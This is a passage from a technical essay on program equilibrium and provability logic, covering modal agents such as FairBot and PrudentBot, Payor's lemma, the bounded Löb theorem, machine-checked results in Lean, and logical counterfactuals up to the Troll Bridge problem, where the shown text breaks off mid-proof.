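where PA proves the equivalence, every letter in φ is inside a box, and Y₁, …, Yₙ are simpler modal agents. X may therefore depend on what is provable about how Z plays against X and against a fixed list of third parties. An agent that consults no third parties has *rank* 0, and in general an agent's rank is higher than that of every agent it consults. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it consults DefectBot.

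Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas of two modal agents determine how they play each other. They first work out the matches with the simpler agents, then substitute the results into the two formulas, which leaves a modalized equation with a unique solution. The result also holds if φ mentions X's own move inside a box, because one can first solve for the letter that stands for that move.

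If PA proves, for every opponent, that two agents Y and Z make the same move against it, then every modal agent also makes the same move against Y as against Z. CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a rewritten copy that behaves the same, so it is not a modal agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Berns has formalized the theory of modal agents in the proof assistant Lean.

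Programs that look different can be the same modal agent. Oesterheld considers a program called CIMCIC, which cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With p for its own cooperation and q for its opponent's, the rule is p ↔ □(p → q). This is the rule of Slepnev's simplest agent, with the opponent's cooperation as the outcome the agent wants. CIMCIC is also equivalent to FairBot, although it seems easier to satisfy because it looks for a proof of a weaker statement. Replacing the boxed formula with ⊤ and substituting the result for p gives the solution □(⊤ → q), which simplifies to FairBot's rule, □q.

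Oesterheld proves that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the program that simulates its opponent all cooperate with one another, once PrudentBot is changed slightly. The simulating program cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot, so PrudentBot has to accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with high enough probability.

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot needs to consult a third party, because any agent of rank 0 that gets FairBot's cooperation also cooperates with CooperateBot. Let X be an agent of rank 0 with the formula φ. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CooperateBot) is equivalent to φ(⊤). FairBot cooperates exactly if PA proves that X does, so X(FairBot) is equivalent to φ(□X(FairBot)). If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves X(FairBot) and therefore also proves □X(FairBot). This makes φ(□X(FairBot)) provably equivalent to φ(⊤), so X provably cooperates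 with CooperateBot.

If X provably cooperates, it can't tell FairBot from CooperateBot, because the two differ only in what they would do if X defected, and X never defects in its own match. PrudentBot gets around this by checking how its opponent plays in another match, against a player that does defect.

In the discussion below *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), its writer proposes a more direct test. The agent would cooperate if PA proved two things: that its opponent cooperates if the agent provably cooperates, and that its opponent defects if the agent provably defects. The test mentions only the agent's own match, so the agent has rank 0 and the theorem applies. Against FairBot the test reduces to □¬□⊥, so the agent defects. The writer later noticed the failure and traced it to the need to assume consistency within the imagined match.

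### No modal agent is best

PrudentBot's good results against four opponents make it a candidate for the best modal agent. Among programs in general, no player is best in the strongest sense, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Modal agents do not raise this problem, since they cannot single out a program by its code, but Barasz and colleagues find three other obstacles to a best modal agent.

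An opponent can reward or punish an agent for its behavior in other matches. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. More generally, if two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So one modal agent can do at least as well as another against every modal opponent only if the two behave identically against all of them.

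JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, whatever X does to JustBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can therefore exploit JustBot. But JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent, so no modal agent treats them differently, and none can exploit JustBot. If we judge agents only by how well they do against modal opponents, we have no reason to prefer FairBot to JustBot.

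The last obstacle is that a modal agent can predict only so much. Barasz and colleagues define a series of slow FairBots, one for each number k:

WaitFairBot(X) ↔ ¬□ᵏ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᵏ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot)).

The first part makes WaitFairBot defect at every height up to k. At greater heights, it cooperates only if X has cooperated with it at every lower height from k upward. Suppose X is a modal agent that defects against DefectBot, and that its move in that match settles on defection by height n. If k is at least n, X also defects against WaitFairBot at height k, because WaitFairBot has behaved like DefectBot at all lower heights. WaitFairBot's condition then fails at every later height, so it never cooperates. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(k+1) cooperates with the WaitFairBot for k, but not with those for larger values of k. As with the evil problems, strong enough axioms can handle any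 given case, but none of these extensions of PA handles every case.

The same limitation has worse effects in other games. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (Mennen 2017) shows that this game has no equilibrium when both players submit modal agents. Any modal agent's move eventually stops changing with height, so a slower agent can wait until then and play the winning reply. This works against any finite list of opponents. Even if one player picks an agent at random, the other can win with probability as close to 1 as desired.

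The essay also changes the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a lone defector gets 10. Two PrudentBots still get 2 each, but both players would average 5 if a fair coin decided which one exploited the other. Players can achieve this in an equilibrium by randomly choosing which modal agents to submit, because the agents' moves at low heights can signal who will exploit whom. The equilibrium requires agents of unboundedly high rank.

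### Payor's lemma

The proof that FairBots cooperate uses Löb's theorem, whose own proof requires a specially constructed self-referential sentence. James Payor found a similar result with a much simpler proof, which Andrew Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x:

```
1.  x → (□x → x)           tautology
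2.  □x → □(□x → x)         necessitation and distribution, from 1
3.  □(□x → x) → x          assumption of the lemma
4.  □x → x                 from 2 and 3
5.  □(□x → x)              necessitation, from 4
6.  x                      from 3 and 5
```

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x is "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if □x → x holds, that is, if it cooperates when it can verify that it will. The lemma states that the group cooperates if verifying its trustworthiness is enough to make it cooperate.

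Critch applies the lemma to three agents that may use different proof systems, each at least as strong as PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □P now mean that all three systems prove P. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. This is the lemma's assumption, so E follows. A reader worried that the agents would also cooperate if they proved that no proof of E exists, since □E → E would then hold vacuously. But no consistent system of this kind can prove that, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

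The argument can be even shorter for two agents. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor pairs a FairBot with an agent that cooperates if PA proves □A → B, where A means that this agent cooperates and B means that FairBot does. FairBot's rule includes □A → B, so the agent finds its proof immediately and cooperates. PA then proves A, so FairBot cooperates too.

The proof of Payor's lemma needs neither a self-referential sentence nor internal necessitation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every modal logic with necessitation and distribution. The agents' own rules still need self-reference, which quining provides. In PA, however, the lemma is no stronger than Löb's theorem, which makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the two results have equivalent assumptions.

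*Comparing Payor & Löb* observes that this equivalence should fail for agents that reason with probabilities, and considers Payor's lemma a better starting point for them. It also objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is too sensitive to the strength of the agents' proof systems. If an agent is confident that both PA and PA+1 are sound, it should hardly matter which one it uses, but using one rather than the other for PrudentBot's second test determines whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

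### Is there only one FairBot?

Payor's condition suggests a FairBot with the rule p ↔ □(□p → q). This agent cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates whenever the agent provably cooperates. Solving for the fixed point again gives □q, so this agent is also equivalent to the original FairBot.

After several such coincidences, *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A reply, worked out with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, shows that this is true if the agent's formula has no nested boxes. Up to equivalence, only four unexploitable agents of rank 0 have such formulas: ⊥, □⊥, □q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □q. Only the last, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself.

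An agent whose rule nests boxes can be unexploitable and cooperate with itself without being equivalent to FairBot. One example is the agent with the rule p ↔ □□q, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable because PA is sound, so if □□q is true, then so is q. Against itself, its rule becomes p ↔ □□p. Since □p implies □□p, PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, so the agent cooperates with itself. PrudentBot distinguishes it from FairBot, cooperating with FairBot but defecting against this agent. The agent's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, so to prove that it defects there, PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥, its own consistency, which it cannot do. Rules with three or more boxes in front of q give further examples, as does a FairBot that searches in PA+1.

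According to a further comment, the new agent is unexploitable, but PA+1 cannot prove this because it cannot even prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. Without that proof, PrudentBot rejects the agent, even though the agent would never take advantage of it.

### Proofs that exist because a program acts on them

FairBots cooperate because of a proof that they cooperate, and that proof exists only because they would act on it. If one of them ignored the proof and defected, "both cooperate" would be false and PA would not prove it. The agent that takes $5 and leaves $10 also chooses because of a proof, and that proof is correct because of how the agent responds to it.

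Whether the result is good depends on which proofs the program responds to. Duclaux and colleagues discuss CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other and get 1 each, although CupodBot may look more generous than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. In the earlier table of four programs that press a button, FairBot against itself corresponds to p ↔ □p, which presses the button, and CupodBot against itself corresponds to p ↔ ¬□¬p, which does not.

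Payor dislikes Löbian cooperation for this reason. In the discussion of Critch's article, he says he wants agents to reason correctly about how their actions affect their opponents, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and then choose it. A self-fulfilling proof is a poor model of this reasoning. He meant his own constructions to do better, but while writing them up he found that the same mechanism yields a proof of Löb's theorem. He later thought they might have a better foundation after all, though he could not yet explain why.

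FairBot never compares payoffs, and an agent that does, such as modal UDT, can lose FairBot's cooperation. FairBot cooperates with modal UDT exactly if PA proves that modal UDT cooperates, just as the stricter predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box exactly if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. The four payoffs are also in the same order, so the table for that predictor applies here too. PA does not prove that modal UDT cooperates, so FairBot defects. Modal UDT misses the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation because it first looks for a proof that some action yields 3. FairBot does get 2 when it plays a copy of itself, since its designer chose in advance which proof it acts on.

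## Proofs of limited length

FairBot and the other proof-searching players need a halting oracle because they have to act when no proof exists. A real program has to stop searching at some point. The simplest way is to fix a number k in advance, check every text of up to k symbols, and treat the search as failed if none is a proof of the sentence. Such a program always halts, but GL no longer describes it, since GL cannot express limits on proof length.

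### Provability within a budget

Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols". (The lower index is a budget, unlike the upper index in □ᵏP, which counts boxes.) Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, counts symbols rather than lines because a three-line proof might contain a line too long for any computer to store. Let S be PA or a stronger system. With budgets attached, Löb's three conditions become:

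- *Necessitation*: if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then S proves □ₖP.
- *Distribution*: S proves □ₘ(P → Q) → (□ₙP → □ₘ₊ₙ₊ₜQ), where the constant t pays for joining the two proofs.
- *Internal necessitation*: S proves □ₖP → □ₑ□ₖP, where e depends on k and is the number of symbols it takes to check a k-symbol proof inside S.

All three conditions still hold, but the last two need a larger length limit on the right of the implication than on the left. This growth stays manageable because a single proof of P(k) for every number k yields a proof of each instance whose length is only a constant plus about the number of digits in k. A program allowed proofs of length k can therefore use a general argument to prove instances in about log k symbols.

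Löb's theorem fails if we replace □ with □ₖ for a fixed k. S can settle whether □ₖP holds by checking every text of up to k symbols. S proves P if one of them is a proof of P, and proves ¬□ₖP otherwise. Either way, S proves □ₖP → P, even when P is 0 = 1. But this proof can be enormous, since the number of texts grows exponentially with k. A useful bounded theorem has to require a short proof of the implication, and Critch does so by requiring one proof that covers every k.

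### The bounded Löb theorem

Critch assumes that S is a first-order system that can represent every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols (as binary notation does), and introduce abbreviations in the middle of a proof. Let P(k) be a formula about k, and let f be a computable function. The theorem is:

Suppose S proves that, for every k, if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then P(k) holds. Then there is a threshold such that S proves P(k) for every k above it.

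For every constant c, f(k) must exceed the work needed to check a proof of length c log k inside S, for large enough k. Critch expects this work to be proportional to the length of the proof in realistic systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

The proof follows Löb's, with a budget on every box. Take f(k) = k, and choose two smaller budgets s and m that grow with k, for example the cube root of k and its square. Then, for all sufficiently large k, S proves:

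```
1.  ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → P(k))              diagonal lemma
2.  □ₛψ(k) → (□ₘ□ₛψ(k) → □ₖP(k))        distribution, from 1
3.  □ₛψ(k) → □ₘ□ₛψ(k)                   internal necessitation
4.  □ₛψ(k) → □ₖP(k)                     from 2 and 3
5.  □ₖP(k) → P(k)                       assumption
6.  □ₛψ(k) → P(k)                       from 4 and 5
7.  ψ(k)                                from 1 and 6
8.  □ₛψ(k)                              necessitation, from 7
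9.  P(k)                                from 6 and 8
```

Line 2 requires s, m and a multiple of log k to add up to less than k. Line 3 requires m symbols to be enough to check a proof of s symbols. Line 8 holds because a single proof establishes line 7 for every large k, so proving each instance takes only about log k symbols, which is less than s. These comparisons hold only from some k onward, which is why there is a threshold. S must also be able to prove them, since the whole argument takes place inside S.

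### DupocBot and CupodBot

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the theorem to DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". This bounded version of FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If S is sound, DupocBot(k) is unexploitable for every k. If k is too small for any relevant proof, it defects against everyone.

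For larger k, let P(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so P(k) is true. S can prove this from the code for all k at once, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k, and the copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

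CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With k = 1,000,000,000, it finds a proof and defects. Two copies with a large k defect against each other, as they do without limits on proof length.

Critch proves that players with different code and different budgets also cooperate once both budgets are large enough, provided that each player's budget includes an extra allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's source code. Some allowance like this is necessary because a proof about an opponent has to include the opponent's code, which can be long. For example, a program with an astronomically large budget needs many symbols just to write that number down.

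The agents don't have to be deterministic either. Critch and colleagues describe a randomized DupocBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. With a large search budget, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or q² if their sources of randomness are known to be independent.

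Searching all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. The theorem holds for any search order, however, and two DupocBots would cooperate at once if the right proof came first. Critch and colleagues conjecture that, with a good search heuristic, two DupocBots could cooperate on an ordinary computer. A heuristic does not help when no proof exists, though. Before defecting against DefectBot, DupocBot(k) must still rule out every text of up to k symbols. If it gives up early, it is following a different rule.

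Nobody has calculated the threshold for a specific system. Levine poses this as an open problem, along with the more general question of how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two particular programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The method of heights also has no bounded counterpart. Critch and colleagues list two missing tools as open problems, a version of GL that tracks proof lengths and a version of the program of Barasz and colleagues that reports the budget each search needs. Until someone develops these, each match requires its own argument.

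### Swapping the two actions

The match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) was difficult to analyze. Without limits on proof length, a table of heights gives the outcome. At height 0 both searches succeed, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every greater height both searches fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for large budgets but could not prove it.

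Critch and colleagues point out a gap in the argument that symmetry forces the two programs to make opposite moves, with DupocBot defecting because it is unexploitable. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the code of either program gives the other, but it doesn't change the proof system they use. Suppose S writes "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1. A sentence about 0 might then have a proof of exactly k symbols while the corresponding sentence about 1 needs k + 1, so one search would succeed and the other fail.

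Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA with two new constants, c and d, for "cooperate" and "defect", and the axiom

(c = 0 ∧ d = 1) ∨ (c = 1 ∧ d = 0),

along with a second axiom that is the same except that c and d have changed places. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and all symbols count equally. The argument then has three steps:

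1. Exchange c and d throughout a proof. The axioms of PA do not mention them, the rules of logic treat all constants alike, and each of the two new axioms turns into the other. The result is therefore a proof of the exchanged sentence, with exactly the same length.
2. Make sure that the exchange also turns each program into its mirror image. A sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by its code number, and exchanging c and d would leave an ordinary numeral as it was. Duclaux and colleagues therefore take the smaller of the code numbers of a program and its mirror image, and name both programs by instructions for filling in the actions of the program with that number. One name fills in c and d, the other d and c. Exchanging the constants then exchanges the names.
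3. It follows that a program's search succeeds exactly when the corresponding search of its mirror image does. If both players are replaced by their mirror images, both moves are reversed. For DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k), this replacement only makes the players trade places, so their moves must be opposite.

Since DupocBot(k) is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates. This holds for every k, whereas the bounded Löb theorem gives results only for k above a threshold.

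The proof depends heavily on the choice of axioms. With only one of the two new axioms, S could still derive the other, but this would take extra symbols. The proof lengths would then no longer match exactly, and the argument could not rule out a mismatch when the shortest proof only just fits the budget. If S defined "cooperate" as 0, exchanging the actions would not even turn every proof into a proof. Duclaux and colleagues therefore present the result as an answer for their own system. Critch and colleagues had asked about any system that meets some general efficiency conditions, and for most such systems the question remains open. A designer who can choose the proof system can choose the symmetric one. The only drawback is that S does not determine which number stands for cooperation, and this does not affect these programs because they never refer to payoffs.

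### Machine-checked matches

Results of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID(k), which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough budget, it defects against everyone. A proof that DIMCID defects would yield a proof of the conditional, because the "if" part would be false, and DIMCID defects when it proves the conditional. By the bounded Löb theorem, a proof that DIMCID defects therefore exists. CooperateBot always cooperates, so against it the conditional is true only because DIMCID defects, and the proof is spurious, like the one in the five-and-ten problem.

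Duclaux and colleagues verified their results in the proof assistant Lean. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's kernel checks the proof of every theorem, so the proofs' validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. A reader still has to check that the definitions express the intended concepts. There are ten of these, on top of the library by Saitou and Noguchi.

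About 96,000 of the lines prove internal necessitation with an explicit bound on proof length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that checking a proof inside S takes a number of symbols proportional to its length. For their system, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, which applies the bound only to proofs whose length is roughly a power of log k. But the bound is of little use for judging practical budgets. Even ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ does not fall below k until k is around 10³², though the true threshold could be far lower.

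The finished library covers twelve programs and 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. It settles 69 of them for all sufficiently large budgets. An earlier Lean formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs and their 45 pairings. Its human-written proofs served as a benchmark for an AI pipeline that turns a description of a strategy in ordinary language into verified theorems about its matches. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results without help. Berns's formalization of modal agents has no limits on proof length, so questions about budgets do not arise there.

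### Certifying that a search has failed

In each of the nine remaining pairings, a program looks for a proof of a sentence that is true only because another search fails, either its opponent's search or its own search in a different match. For example, a program called DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what its opponent did. DBot cooperates with DupocBot(k) because DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove that this search fails.

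A successful search is cheap to certify. The proof that makes two DupocBots cooperate has a length of about log k, and checking it inside S takes at most a power of that, which is far less than k when k is large. If a search fails, S can also prove that it fails, by going through all the texts. But nothing guarantees that this proof fits into k symbols, and sometimes it provably does not. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

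```
def AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that
        AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)
    if there is one: cooperate
    else: defect
```

If AntiBot(k) played against itself and found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, the search must fail, and AntiBot(k) defects. The sentence "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails could be extended by a few lines to prove this sentence, so proving that the search fails also takes about k symbols or more. AntiBot is the bounded version of the program that presses a button unless it can prove that it will. PA has no proof of what the unbounded program does. S does have a proof that AntiBot(k) defects, but it is too long for AntiBot(k) to find.

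The match between DupocBot and CupodBot is another example. The statement "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" is true for every k because CupodBot's search fails, but in the symmetric system the statement never has a proof of at most k symbols. If it did, DupocBot(k) would cooperate.

In the undecided pairings, nobody knows whether the proof fits within the length limit. A program called CupodTrollBot(k) defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is identical to that of CupodBot(k), and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's code is different, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it, but it is unclear whether DupocBot(k) can prove this within k symbols. S has a short proof that DupocBot(k) is not CupodBot(k). But to show that no text of at most k symbols proves the opposite, S must also prove that no contradiction can be derived in S within about k symbols. CupodTrollBot cooperates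 either way, while DupocBot cooperates if its proof fits and defects if it doesn't.

The match between CupodBot(k) and a bounded CIMCIC is also open. It has three possible results, depending on the answers to two questions of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens in each case. For their tables, they assume that no such proof fits, and they label the results accordingly.

### How long is a proof of "no contradiction within n symbols"?

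Let Con(n), also written ¬□ₙ⊥, be the sentence that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, because only finitely many texts need checking. The *bounded consistency problem* is whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot(k) found a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then S could prove Con(n) for some n slightly less than k, using only slightly more than k symbols. A proof that Con(n) takes at least 2n symbols to prove, for example, would therefore show that DupocBot defects in this match.

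*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) surveys what logicians know about these lengths. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on the system. His proof uses a sentence, similar to the one about AntiBot, that states that it has no proof of at most n symbols. This sentence is true, so all its proofs are longer than n symbols, but it has a short derivation from Con(n). A very short proof of Con(n) would therefore give the sentence a proof of at most n symbols, which is impossible.

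Friedman's bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If S proved its own consistency, it could prove Con(n) by substituting n into the general statement, which takes about log n symbols. For large n, this proof would be shorter than the bound allows.

Friedman also asked whether polynomially many symbols are enough, and Pudlák showed that they are for many systems, including PA and the standard axioms of set theory. His proof uses the fact that S can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though by Tarski's theorem it cannot do so for all its sentences. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity, so S can prove, without going through all the texts, that every line of such a proof is true and therefore that the last line is not a contradiction.

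These results leave the bounded consistency problem open, because n^ε can be much smaller than n and a polynomial in n can be much larger. The best bounds that Pudlák reports are for systems with finitely many axioms in which a proof may name an object once it has shown that such an object exists. In these systems, the length lies between a constant multiple of n/(log n)² and a constant multiple of n. Even these bounds would not be precise enough, because a program with a budget of k cannot find a proof of 2k symbols.

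### A larger budget or a stronger system

The unbounded agents faced a similar obstacle, since PA cannot prove that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails. PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in PA+1. When searches are limited, S can prove every such fact, and only the length of the proof matters. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that the budget can be increased but that there is no stronger system to move to.

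Their own bounded PrudentBot runs both of its tests in S, with the same limit of k symbols per proof. It cooperates with DupocBot(k) and with a copy of itself only if S has a proof, at most k symbols long, that a search for proofs of up to k symbols has failed. Otherwise it defects against both, like the unbounded PrudentBot that runs both tests in PA.

But a designer can give the two tests different budgets. By Pudlák's upper bound, a suitable polynomial in k should be enough for the second test to confirm that a search of k symbols has failed. Despite what Duclaux and colleagues say, the second test can also use a stronger system. If it adds the consistency of S as an axiom, Con(k) follows by substitution in about log k symbols, so the original budget is enough once k is large. In either case, PrudentBot should then cooperate with DupocBot(k) and with itself, by the bounded Löb theorem.

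The first remedy has limits, just as no fixed number of consistency axioms was enough for every unbounded opponent. If the opponent has a larger budget, the second test needs a still larger one. The remedy may also be impractical against opponents that search in a stronger system. To confirm in PA that a k-symbol search in PA+1 has failed, one generally has to prove that PA+1 has no contradiction within about k symbols. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that the length of such proofs cannot be polynomial in k. Proving the conjecture would be very hard because, as Pudlák notes, it would also prove that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, a program that reasons in PA would need an impractically large budget to confirm such a failure, while adding the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom would reduce the required budget to about log k.

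## Why a provable "if" is not a counterlogical "if"

A larger budget or a stronger proof system lets an agent prove more conditionals, but it doesn't change what a provable conditional means. PA proves "if the agent takes action A, the outcome is U" when U holds in every possibility consistent with PA where the agent takes A. A deliberating agent wants to know what taking A would bring about. In many problems the provable outcome is also the one A would bring about. The two differ when the agent doesn't take A in any possibility consistent with PA, or takes it only in strange ones.

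### Conditionals with a refuted "if"

We can imagine how encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve). As Soares and Fallenstein point out, this would still seem sensible after someone had proved that P ≠ NP. But everything follows from a refuted sentence, so formally P = NP would then imply "encryption would improve" just as well as "encryption would fail". Similarly, if PA proves that an agent does not take some action, it also proves "if the agent takes this action, then X" for every X.

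The agents that choose well avoid this trouble by how they respond to proofs, either following the chicken rule or searching from the best payoff down. Responding this way does not make a conditional with a refuted "if" any more informative.

Soares and Fallenstein call this protection "self-referential trickery" because it works only for an agent that reasons about itself, not for their program that always returns Low. They also doubt that "What should such a program have done?" is a clear question. They ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent too. They also ask which laws of logic a program would break if it returned something other than what it returns, and what would then happen to other programs.

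### Asking about another agent's choice

Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* separates two questions that an observer might ask about an agent. The physical question is what would happen if a different program replaced the agent. The optimality theorem for modal UDT compares agents in this way. The logical question is what would have happened if this same program had returned a different action.

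To answer the logical question, Fallenstein proposes a test that guards against vacuity. Action i leads to outcome j if PA proves aᵢ → uⱼ and does not prove ¬aᵢ. There are three cases:

- PA does not refute the action and proves an outcome for it, which is then the answer.
- PA refutes the action and therefore proves every outcome for it. The test gives no answer.
- PA proves no outcome for the action. Again the test gives no answer.

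For the program that always returns Low, the test gives no answer about the other two actions. This seems right. The program's action letters are just ⊥, ⊥ and ⊤, and a formula describing the world might be ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). Nothing in that formula shows which symbols stand for the program's choice and which would have been there anyway.

The test also gives no answer about action 1 when modal UDT faces a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 at heights 0 and 2, with a different outcome each time, so PA does not prove that action 1 leads to either outcome. An observer who sees the test fail has no reason to expect the agent to choose well.

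When the test gives an answer for every action, modal UDT always takes an action that is best according to those answers. Its search stops at the best outcome among the answers, because any better outcome it could stop at would also be an answer. Fallenstein calls this result "rather trivial". The result is useful only if the answers are right.

### A definite answer that seems wrong

Fallenstein then found a problem in which the test answers for every action and one answer seems wrong. Action 2 always brings the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it brings the worst:

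```
u₁ (best)    ↔  a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
u₂ (middle)  ↔  a₂
u₃ (worst)   ↔  a₁ ∧ □¬a₁
```

In reality nobody ever gets the worst outcome. If PA proves that an agent does not take action 1, then the agent does not take it, because PA is sound. So every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(a₁ → u₁) | true | false | false |
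| □(a₂ → u₁) | true | true | false |
| □(a₁ → u₂) | true | false | false |
| □(a₂ → u₂) | true | true | true |
| Action taken | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| □¬a₁ | true | false | false |
| Outcome | worst | middle | middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at height 0, so a₁ is equivalent to □⊥. At height 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the agent does not take action 1, so action 1 leads to the worst outcome, u₃, there. Since the agent takes action 1 nowhere else, PA proves a₁ → u₃ but not ¬a₁. So by Fallenstein's test, action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

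Logicians describe the possibilities that PA leaves open as *models* of PA, which are structures in which all its axioms hold. PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model. Some models contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in some of these an extra number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction". The agent in effect treats models as possible worlds and judges an action by the models in which it takes that action. The chicken rule, or the best-first search that replaces it here, ensures that such models exist. But if the agent takes the action in them only because they contain a "proof" that it does not, they are poor evidence of what would normally happen if it took the action.

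Changing the search order does not help. If the agent considers action 2 first, it takes action 2 at height 0 and action 1 at height 1. At height 1, PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, so the agent gets the worst outcome there and then returns to action 2.

The optimality theorem does not cover this problem, because the problem is not provably extensional. An agent that always takes action 1 and an agent that takes it if and only if PA is consistent both take action 1 at height 1, but only the second gets the worst outcome there, because it did not take action 1 at height 0. A stronger system helps in this instance, since modal UDT over PA+1 takes action 1 at every height and gets the best outcome. But if the penalty depends on proofs in PA+1 instead, that agent fails as well.

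Stronger axioms cannot fix the conditional about the original agent. Any system that extends PA still proves that if this agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome. PA+1 also proves that the agent does not take action 1, so the test gives no answer in PA+1, and no true axiom makes the test give the answer "best".

In the evil problems, PA proves that modal UDT gets the same outcome whichever action it takes, and this seems to be true. In Fallenstein's example, by contrast, the agent fails because it relies on a conditional that seems false.

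### Troll Bridge

A related problem comes with a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. There is also a worse route through the stream. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, gives these payoffs:

- The agent gets 10 if it crosses and PA is consistent.
- It gets −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent.
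- It gets 0 if it does not cross.

Suppose the agent is modal UDT and considers crossing before staying. Let c mean that it crosses and b that its payoff is −10. PA proves that staying pays 0, so the search never gets as far as −10. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0. The following argument, carried out in PA, shows that it does not cross:

```
 1.  □(c → b)                          supposition
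 2.  c                                 supposition
 3.  □(c → U = 10) or □(c → U = 0)     from 2 and the agent's rule
 4.  □¬c                               from 1 and 3
 5.  □□(c → U = 10)                    from 4
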